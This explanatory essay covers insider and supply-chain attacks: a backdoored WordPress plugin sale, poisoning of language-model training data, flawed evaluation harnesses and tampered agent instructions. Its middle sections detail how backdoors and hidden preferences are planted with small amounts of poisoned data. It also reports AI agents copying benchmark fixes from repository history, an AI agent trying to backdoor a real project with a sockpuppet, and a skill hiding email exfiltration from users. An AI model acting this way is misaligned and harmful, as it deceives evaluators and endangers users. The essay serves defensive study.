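The most detailed account is Austin Ginder's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*, on anchor.host. Ginder looks after WordPress sites for clients and traced the attack through hundreds of saved copies of one client's site. A team in India had built the plugins from about 2015. By late 2024 their revenue had fallen by 35 to 45 percent, and one of the founders listed the business on Flippa, a marketplace for online companies. The buyer, known publicly only as "Kris", paid a six-figure sum.

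The buyer's first commit, on 8 August 2025, contained the backdoor. The accompanying note described it as a check for compatibility with a new WordPress version. The backdoor stayed inactive for almost eight months. On 5 and 6 April 2026 the attacker activated it and used it to insert spam that only Google's crawler could see, so site owners had no obvious reason to look. WordPress.org closed all the plugins on 7 April and forced an update the next day. The update disabled the backdoor but left the inserted spam in place on sites that already had it.

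A vulnerability record from the security company Wordfence (2026) confirms that the plugins' owner sold them to a malicious buyer, who put a backdoor in all of them.

The sellers granted control willingly, and the buyer hid their aim and attacked users. But the buyer did no useful work. People trusted the plugins because of the sellers' years of work, and the buyer got that trust along with the business. The eight months of waiting resemble Jia Tan's patience only superficially, because the buyer had already added the backdoor, whereas Jia Tan added one near the end, after doing useful work.

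Nobody had to tell users about the change of owner, which helped the buyer. WordPress.org had no process for reviewing such changes and didn't notify the sites that ran the plugins, according to anchor.host. The same method had been used in 2017, when someone bought Display Widgets, a plugin with 200,000 installations, for $15,000, added spam to it, and went on to compromise at least nine plugins in the same way.

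Selling a project is often an honest way for a maintainer to get paid. npm's *the security risks of changing package owners* describes a maintainer who offered the koa-router package for sale to support their work. A notice of new ownership would at least let users decide whether to trust the buyer. Such a notice would have helped less in the xz case, because Collin never left and the project gained a second maintainer.

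### Earned trust or elapsed time

A long-term takeover depends on a maintainer trusting the attacker enough to hand over a project, so a long attack doesn't always qualify. Some attacks have lasted longer than the one on xz without earning anyone's trust. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023. After more than three years, they had eight packages and about 40,000 downloads.

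Attackers can also wait after stealing an account. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace release files of a tool from the cloud company OVHcloud with software that steals secrets. Researchers traced the compromise of the account back to March. Despite the seven months of access, this doesn't count as a long-term takeover, because the hacker used someone else's account.

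The four conditions therefore set no minimum duration. Time matters because useful work takes time, and so does a maintainer's decision to rely on the person doing it. A contributor who earned commit access with three weeks of excellent work and then attacked the project's users would meet all four conditions. AI might shorten the process, though the public evidence is still thin. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which an AI agent spent 34 hours trying to backdoor a real open-source project and used a sockpuppet when challenged.

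Of the confirmed attacks, only xz clearly meets all four conditions, though the hidden aim during its early years is an inference. The event-stream attack is the next closest, and it could qualify if an offer of help and a few small commits count as real work. Suspicious approaches to JavaScript projects in the OpenJS Foundation and to F-Droid, an app catalog for Android, don't qualify because the maintainers refused them. One clear case is too few to estimate how often such takeovers succeed or how long they usually take.

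## Changes to training data

Data poisoning is altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The resulting behavior can be general, such as a preference for one car maker in every conversation, or it can appear only under a condition the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase in a request. Researchers call the conditional kind a backdoor too, although it consists of altered weights, not code. Developers can find a general shift by testing for it, but they usually miss a conditional behavior because they don't know which condition to try.

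An attacker first needs a way to change the data. A web page is enough for some data, while other data requires a job or a maintainer's trust.

### Who can change each kind of data

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of web text. They then post-train it on much smaller datasets to turn it into an assistant or an agent. Some of these datasets are curated collections of requests with good answers. Others contain human preference data, which people create by comparing two answers and marking the better one.

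Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, distinguish two ways of publishing a web-scale collection. Some maintainers publish only an index of web addresses with captions or labels, and users download the contents themselves. LAION-5B lists five billion images this way, and whoever owns an address can change what later users receive. Other publishers copy the contents at one time and distribute that snapshot, as Wikipedia and Common Crawl regularly do. Volunteers revert vandalism on Wikipedia within a few minutes on average, but an edit in place when Wikipedia makes a snapshot stays in that copy permanently.

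Nobody reads these collections in full. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that site owners decide who may post on their pages, and the model's developer later filters what the crawler copied. The filters judge each page as a whole and remove, for example, repetitive or low-quality pages. They aren't designed to detect attacks.

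Curated datasets get more scrutiny. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually assemble post-training data privately, so an outsider can't simply add to it. But developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That paper adds that researchers have studied this route less than the one through the public web.

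Preference data comes largely from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In a public dataset from Anthropic, a single annotator chose the prompt and ranked the two answers for each comparison, according to *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). Other researchers reuse the dataset, including Hu's team, which used it for the safety part of its post-training in 2026.

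### Getting altered data into a web-scale collection

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attacker could really do it. They looked at ten popular datasets, all published as lists of web addresses for images. The owners of some of the listed domains had stopped paying for them, so anyone could buy them. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M.

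The researchers bought some of the lapsed addresses, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method, but found only a speculator who had bought an address and was showing advertisements on it.

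The maintainers of six of the ten datasets then adopted the integrity checks the researchers recommended, which let users confirm that a downloaded file matches the one originally listed. The researchers also supplied patches that let the most popular download tool run these checks, and they told Wikipedia about the weakness in its snapshots. But the checks didn't become standard. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared still lacked them, and LAION-5B's checks covered the images' addresses and captions but not the images themselves.

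Carlini and colleagues assumed that every dataset maintainer was honest, so their results cover attacks by outsiders and do not measure what a hostile maintainer could do.

Graf and colleagues studied another way outsiders could add text to training data, through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They inserted comments into saved copies of crawled pages instead of posting on real sites. Of the sampled pages, 3.4 percent had comments. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of those then survived filtering. By multiplying the three shares, they estimated that such text would reach a finished dataset through about 0.13 percent of crawled documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the open collection whose filters they used.

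To get a few hundred documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages. The researchers consider this feasible with automated tools. They acknowledge that sites may block such tools in ways their method can't detect, and that other developers' filters may be stricter. Advertisements didn't work because their content doesn't appear in the crawled text.

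### How much altered data it takes

Souly and colleagues, working mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, as many researchers had assumed. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on so much text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, or parameters.

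The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text made little difference to the attack.

The planted behavior was modest. The model produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared and otherwise wrote normally. The researchers chose this behavior partly because they could measure it during pretraining. In a smaller experiment, they made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They didn't test whether either behavior would survive realistic post-training, and they write that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

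The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a certain phrase followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

A similarly small number of examples can poison preference data. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), 1,000 poisoned comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset, or 2,000 in another, were enough to plant a behavior involving mentions of a chosen name. A crowdworker who does many tasks might contribute that many, although the experiment simulated the attack without real crowdworkers.

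### Whether later training removes a planted behavior

Poisoned pretraining data matters to users only if its effects survive post-training. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave another. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. One method provoked bad behavior and trained the model against it, but this could teach the model to recognize the trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

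A later replication with two Llama models had more mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five model versions that repeated a hostile phrase under a set condition. Ordinary training on helpful answers mostly removed the behavior from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked fully or mostly on four of the five. The behavior was hardest to remove from a small model without the reasoning about deception, the opposite of what the original study would suggest. When the researchers taught the pirate models to speak normally again, the behavior came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. They conclude that lasting backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* implied.

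In both experiments, the researchers trained the behavior directly into a finished model, which requires far more access than a dataset contributor has. Two 2026 studies more closely resemble a real attack because they poisoned only the pretraining data and kept post-training clean.

Graf and colleagues gave models a general preference for one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, by including a small share of comments favoring it in the training text. The models had up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before post-training, the largest model preferred the favored company in 71.5 percent of test pairs, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After post-training, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 percent, so most of the effect had gone. About 40 percent of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15 percent in the two largest.

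Hu and colleagues planted a conditional behavior that survived later training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put each through three rounds of clean post-training to make an agent that types commands into a computer. When the condition was met, the agent was supposed to run a command chosen by the attacker. The 4-billion-parameter agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts, and the smaller agents did so on 51.9 and 13.1 percent. Without the condition, the agents almost never ran the command. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of a clean model on standard tests.

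The result depended heavily on the condition. With a different type, the largest agent's figure fell to 10.5 percent.

The poisoned share in these main runs was 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Souly's 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. At a share of 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, Hu's largest agent still showed the behavior at a rate above zero. The figure of 250 documents therefore can't simply be applied to more harmful behavior, but the amounts needed may still be small.

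The two 2026 studies found opposite trends with model size. Post-training erased more of the effect in larger models in Graf's study, but less in Hu's. One possible reason is that ordinary post-training keeps correcting a model's general habits but rarely includes the condition that triggers the attacker's behavior, which would leave that behavior untouched. Nobody has tested this directly, and all of these models were small by current standards.

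### Data that looks harmless

A reviewer could in principle read a small curated dataset from beginning to end, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) made it less certain that this would help. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. *Nature* published an expanded version of the paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

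More worrying traits spread the same way. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with broadly harmful tendencies gave harmful answers, such as endorsing violence, about 10 percent of the time. A student trained on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, after the researchers kept only correct and innocent-looking ones, gave harmful answers about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

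The effect appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same model or a closely matched one. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem consistent with this. If the two start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that learns to imitate the teacher, on any data, changes its weights in a direction that doesn't oppose the teacher's change (the inner product of the two changes is never negative). The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect will be after full training. Nature Asia reports that the researchers regard the traits they tested as simplistic and the mechanism as unclear.

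Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt, not far above the original 8.9 percent. But they tested models with public weights, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so their explanation may not apply to the OpenAI models in the original study.

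In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a stronger version of the effect in more ordinary data. They used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 requests and answers. The altered answers looked merely brief, but models trained on them came to favor a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The preference passed between models from different companies, which Cloud's version generally couldn't do. Its strength varied a lot between models. On the test for favoring Reagan, one model scored 96 percent and another 6 percent, while models trained on clean data scored zero.

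The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In one, they told a model exactly how the attack worked and had it remove suspicious examples. In another, a model rewrote every answer. None consistently stopped the attack. Auditing the trained model sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but less often when the behavior was conditional.

Someone can change a model's behavior by selecting which training entries to use, without altering any of them, so a check of each entry would find only genuine data. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that models trained on comparisons selected from an existing preference dataset acquired a target behavior, even though the comparisons looked unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on this finding, using selections of 25,000 comparisons from a pool of 740,000 to make models flatter their users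 or behave harmfully. It also tests a method for recovering a description of the hidden influence from the data.

### Does an attacker need anyone's trust?

Anyone can publish a web page, so if a few hundred pages can poison a model, an attacker has little reason to spend years earning a maintainer's trust, as Jia Tan did. Research on web data largely supports this objection. The attackers in Carlini's, Graf's and Hu's scenarios hold no position in any project, and Hu's attackers don't need access to post-training.

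Publishing on the web is an uncertain method, though, because the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will crawl or which will pass the filters. Months may also go by before anyone trains on them. If the attacker wants a general shift in the model, Graf's results suggest that clean post-training may remove most of it.

An attacker can avoid these problems by targeting small curated sets, and access to those depends on trust. The maintainer of such a set knows what it contains and decides what to add or leave out. Draganov and colleagues found that the success of their attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not on the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. With this method, a stranger who slipped a few examples into a large set would therefore achieve little, while a maintainer could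 replace a large part of a set. An attack that works by selecting comparisons from a preference set also requires control over the selection.

The objection therefore holds best for conditional behaviors planted in pretraining data, and trust matters more for general shifts and for data that has to look harmless. This division is tentative because in Souly's fine-tuning results a fixed number of examples was enough. That suggests even a minor contributor to a curated set could do damage with some conditional behaviors, although a trusted position would make it easier.

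### No confirmed case by a dataset's own maintainer

There is no publicly confirmed case of a maintainer deliberately poisoning their own dataset to change how models behave. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) surveyed data poisoning, and its real-world cases include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post offensive messages in 2016; the Wikipedia and LAION demonstrations by Carlini and colleagues; and the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. In all three, the people who supplied or could have supplied the bad data were outsiders.

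As with long cons in software, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Hu's poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so users might not notice the poisoning.

*I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up for 6 months* is an unconfirmed account of something close to a takeover. The poster claims to have planted a backdoor in their own dataset. According to the post, about 2,400 people downloaded it before Hugging Face removed it, and the company told the poster that it had no way to notify those people. The post also says that Hugging Face scans models for malicious code but that nobody reviews datasets. Even if the account is true, this wasn't a takeover, because the poster had published the dataset themselves.

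## Changes to evaluation software

Unlike altered training data, an altered evaluation harness changes what people believe about a model without changing the model itself. A wrong score can make a weak model look ready for release or hide an ability that safety testers are looking for.

### From question to score

Inspect is an open-source evaluation harness created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has three main parts. A dataset pairs each question with the expected answer or with grading guidance. A solver puts the question to the model, sometimes with extra instructions or a round of self-criticism, and collects the output. A scorer then compares the output with the expected answer, either by matching text or by asking another model to grade it.

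Even a multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. MMLU, published in 2020, covers 57 subjects and gives four possible answers to each question. The harness's developers have to decide how to word the prompt, how many solved examples to show first (usually five), and what counts as the model's answer. The harness can accept only the letter the model writes, or it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters and take the highest. The second method can give the model credit even when it would have written something else.

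Tests for coding agents need more software. For each task in SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, the evaluation harness gives the agent a bug report and a copy of a real project from just before someone fixed the bug. The agent edits the code, and the harness then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The score therefore depends on those tests and on what else the agent can find in its copy of the project.

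### Who maintains the shared harnesses

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness was the backend for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. *lm-eval 0.4.12* reports that hundreds of papers have used the harness and that dozens of organizations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use it internally. The project's review process is fairly open, and its maintainers have a lot of work. In September 2025, ecosyste.ms counted 628 open issues.

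The security company Socket lists only two maintainers for the Inspect package. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a set of notes on a talk by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, reports that the institute uses the package for nearly all of its automated evaluations and that Anthropic and DeepMind have also adopted it.

A companion project, Inspect Evals, collects more than 200 ready-made tests. It began in 2024 as a community effort, and its maintainers organized groups of volunteers to write tests, as they describe in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025). In a funding request, Arcadia Impact, which then managed the project, listed quick replies to outside contributors' reports and pull requests as one of its three main objectives.

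The project has since become much more restrictive. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it and accepts pull requests only from contributors it has approved, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Others can still report bugs but can't submit fixes. People with a new test keep the code themselves and add a listing to a register. According to the register's guide from Inspect Evals, an AI system checks each listing, including for security problems, and a maintainer can overrule it. These rules keep out casual attackers but would be a smaller obstacle to someone willing to earn approval first, as Jia Tan did with xz.

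### Decisions that rest on scores

OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions about deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases and distort research priorities. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that companies use coding scores to choose which tools to buy. Regulators are also starting to rely on benchmarks, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies.

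A harness error can change which model a company releases or buys, and so affect how AI systems behave in practice. The chance that someone will catch such an error is hard to measure directly, but several honest mistakes give some idea of it.

### One test with three sets of scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face investigated by running the same models through three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness. The scores are the share of questions answered correctly, and guessing would give about 0.25.

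| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B scored higher than Falcon-40B with two of the programs and lower with the third, the EleutherAI harness. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher with the harness than with the other two programs, so the harness did not lower every model's score.

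The prompts differed only in small ways, such as whether the word "Choices" appeared before the answers. The programs also scored the answers differently. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM required the model to produce the right letter, and EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each letter together with its text. All three methods are defensible, so a reviewer reading any one of the programs might have found nothing wrong.

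Users noticed the difference because they had a published number to compare with. They noticed it within months at most, since the leaderboard's first scores used code from January of that year. EleutherAI's contributors then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. But in May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still described problems that made MMLU scores hard to compare.

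Errors in answer keys can last much longer. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, two University of Colorado Boulder researchers reported 63 wrong answer keys in MMLU, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions and examined 69 with disputed answer keys. The keys had been in circulation for six years, though others may have spotted some of the errors earlier.

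### Answers left in the test environment

SWE-bench's setup software copied a project's whole history, then reset the files to their state before the bug fix. The copy could still contain later versions of the code, including the fix.

In a side note to a July 2025 post about reducing SWE-bench's disk usage, an engineer at Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, wrote that a model could in principle look up the later code in the history. The engineer thought this probably wasn't happening yet. Epoch AI left the history in place because its copies were supposed to match the originals exactly.

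Later in 2025, people reading records of agents' runs on SWE-bench, which had been public since 2023, found that some agents had looked up the fix in the repository's later history and applied it. The benchmark's developers said they had believed their code removed that history, and that only recent models seemed to take advantage of the gap. They thought few runs were affected, though they had made only a preliminary search. They then removed the later history from the official copies.

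Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, was still using copies it had stored before the correction when it ran tests in June 2026. Jain reports the tests in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The agent took the fix from the project's history in 9 percent of the runs and found it on the public web in 57 percent.

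When Jain closed off both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. An unchanged harness that passed review in 2024 could therefore give misleading results with newer models in 2026. Jain notes that the exact gaps depend on the prompts. Telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer.

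### The 2026 audits

In 2024, OpenAI tried to prevent bad tests by asking software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers per problem. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in the industry. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set even if all the unaudited ones were sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. In one flawed problem, the hidden tests required a function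 with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. The flaws had remained for 18 months in one of the field's most closely watched benchmarks.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then conducted the most detailed public audit of the year, on SWE-Bench Pro itself. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

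Some tests lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions because they required details the instructions left out, while others raised scores by accepting incomplete solutions. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, the best model, with a pass rate of 80.3 percent, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed the missing details, benefited from lenient tests, or reproduced the published fix. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

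Safety and alignment benchmarks may be more flawed than coding benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 14.1 percent of the coding tasks and 42.2 percent of the safety and alignment tasks, where scoring often depends on another model's judgment. Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models.

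These percentages are less certain than OpenAI's because an AI agent did most of the work. As a check, Wang and colleagues compared the agent's findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had independently set out to fix, and the agent had found 14 of them. Just over half of the agent's findings on that benchmark matched one of the maintainers' fixes, although some of the rest were real faults the maintainers had missed.

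### Private tests and second opinions

One objection is that a laboratory with its own private tests and several harnesses would not be misled by one bad score. Public documents support part of this. OpenAI reports results on internal and external benchmarks. For one of its tests, GDPval, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Cursor prefers a benchmark built from code that isn't public.

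Independent runs can also confirm a score. Epoch AI compared several harnesses on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and found that nearly all used different prompts and settings. Developers' reported scores still matched those from independent runs. People would probably notice a large distortion in the scores of a well-known public test, as they did with MMLU.

Keeping test questions private doesn't help if the program that scores the answers is wrong, and many organizations now use the same program. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* discusses the drawbacks of giving up an in-house harness, including slower changes and less control. Apollo, which tests models for deception, still gave up its own after a three-month trial, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic has used an open tool called Petri in the alignment assessments of every Claude model since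 Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic handed development of the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026.

Private arrangements can go wrong too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, which it traced to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's two audit reports don't say whether the company scores its internal tests with more than one independently written harness. The objection is strongest for famous public tests and weakest for specialized safety tests, because fewer outsiders run those and there may be no other published score to compare.

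### Deliberate tampering

There is no publicly known case of someone deliberately altering a shared harness to change models' scores. The closest thing to a search for cheating examined submitted answers rather than the harness. In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) described checking submissions to its leaderboards for solutions identical to the official ones. On the Verified set, 6.7 percent of the solutions in the average submission were identical.

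One submission from August 2024 stood out with 78.7 percent. Its file contained 2,236 solutions instead of 500, and only 16 of the 500 that counted were identical to the official ones. The developers concluded that someone had uploaded the wrong file, probably with official solutions mixed in by accident. Nobody had examined the anomaly for 15 months, although the file was in a public repository. The developers planned to run the check on all later submissions.

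Nothing suggests bad intent behind the errors in MMLU or SWE-bench either, and the software's maintainers corrected them in public. But deliberate errors in scoring code look much like accidental ones. If someone had tampered with a harness and a user had found and fixed the problem, it might well be on record as an ordinary bug.

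## Changes to shared agent instructions

A changed instruction can take effect the next time an agent reads the file, without the training run that poisoned data requires. The attacker therefore only needs to be able to edit text that the agent treats as guidance.

### Four kinds of instructions

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its model to set the model's role, tone and limits. The company's staff write it and can replace it for all users at once, at any time. Users often can't see it, so any review has to happen inside the company.

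Project rule files sit next to the code in a software repository and give coding agents instructions, such as how to run the project's tests or which folders to leave alone. Many agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, while Anthropic's Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. According to jedi.be's *Intercepting Prompt Injection at the Syscall Level*, Claude Code reads the file as soon as someone opens the project, before they type anything. Changes to a rule file go through the same pull requests as changes to code, and everyone who copies the repository gets the version its maintainers last merged.

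A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and often scripts. Users install it by copying the folder to where the agent looks for skills. People find skills through public registries, and a skill's publisher controls its later versions. Review was minimal at first. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two large registries in January 2026 and found that both mainly listed whatever skills they found in public GitHub repositories, without vetting them.

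An agent reads an outside tool's description to learn what the tool does and when to use it. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI systems to other software. Whoever runs the MCP server, the program that offers the tools, writes the descriptions and can rewrite them after a user has approved the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, notes that the programs on the user's side don't alert anyone when a description changes.

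### How text comes to work like code

A language model receives the system prompt, the rule file, any loaded skill and the user's request as one long text and writes a reply. In an agent, other software reads the reply and carries out the actions in it, such as running a command or sending a message. If a rule file contains an instruction to run the tests before every change, the agent writes the command and the surrounding software runs it with the user's permissions. A harmful instruction in the same file can be carried out in the same way. The attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the agent is built to follow written instructions.

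Liu and colleagues found a skill disguised as an ordinary email helper. Its text contained instructions for agents to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address and to keep this from the user. An agent might have followed these instructions, even though they would have alarmed a person who read them.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates privilege from authority. A newly installed skill gives the agent no new access, but it gives the skill's author a say in how the agent uses the access it already has. The researchers examined 6,309 skills from two registries and found signs that half could run commands on the user's computer and that 13 percent could reach passwords or other credentials.

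The skill format has a field in which authors can list the tools a skill uses. The field works as advance approval, although it looks like a set of permissions. At least one major agent no longer asks the user to confirm the listed tools, but it leaves all the others available. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header had the field filled in, and 59 percent of those entries understated what the skill could do.

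For an attacker, though, text is less dependable than code because its effect depends on how a particular model responds. The model may misread an instruction, overlook it, or recognize it as an attack and refuse, whereas a computer runs a valid program the same way each time.

### Grok and Amazon Q

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to dozens of posts, many of them about unrelated subjects (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*). Users noticed the same day because the replies were public and plainly out of place.

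xAI explained itself on Thursday. In its statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the company said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt at around 3:15 that morning to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented" and promised measures to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. By then it had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where outsiders can comment on each change.

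The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI also blamed an unauthorized modification for a similar incident in February 2025. Whatever xAI did afterward, someone could still get around its review three months later.

The May incident is the clearest public example of a behavior change. A few lines of text changed what a widely used chatbot told the public, without malicious code or retraining. But almost everything known about the cause comes from xAI, which didn't explain how the person avoided review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company didn't say what happened to the staff involved.

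If an employee made the change, as xAI's promised measures imply, then the company had willingly given that person access, presumably in return for real work. This makes the incident more like a long-term takeover than a break-in would be. But nothing public suggests that the person joined xAI, or sought access to the prompt, with the hidden aim of making this change. The incident is more like the node-ipc case, in which a trusted maintainer misused a position that they seem to have gained honestly.

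The attacker in the Amazon Q case had no position in the project. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 someone inserted code into the extension's public repository. The vulnerability record *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) describes the code as designed to call the assistant's command-line agent when the extension started. The code was meant to give the agent a harmful instruction, and the security company Nudge Security considered users' files and cloud resources theoretically at risk.

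The AWS bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attacker's access to an overly permissive GitHub token in the project's automated build system. The attacker used the token to commit the change directly, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. Users downloaded that version, but a syntax error kept the code from working, so it changed nothing in customers' systems.

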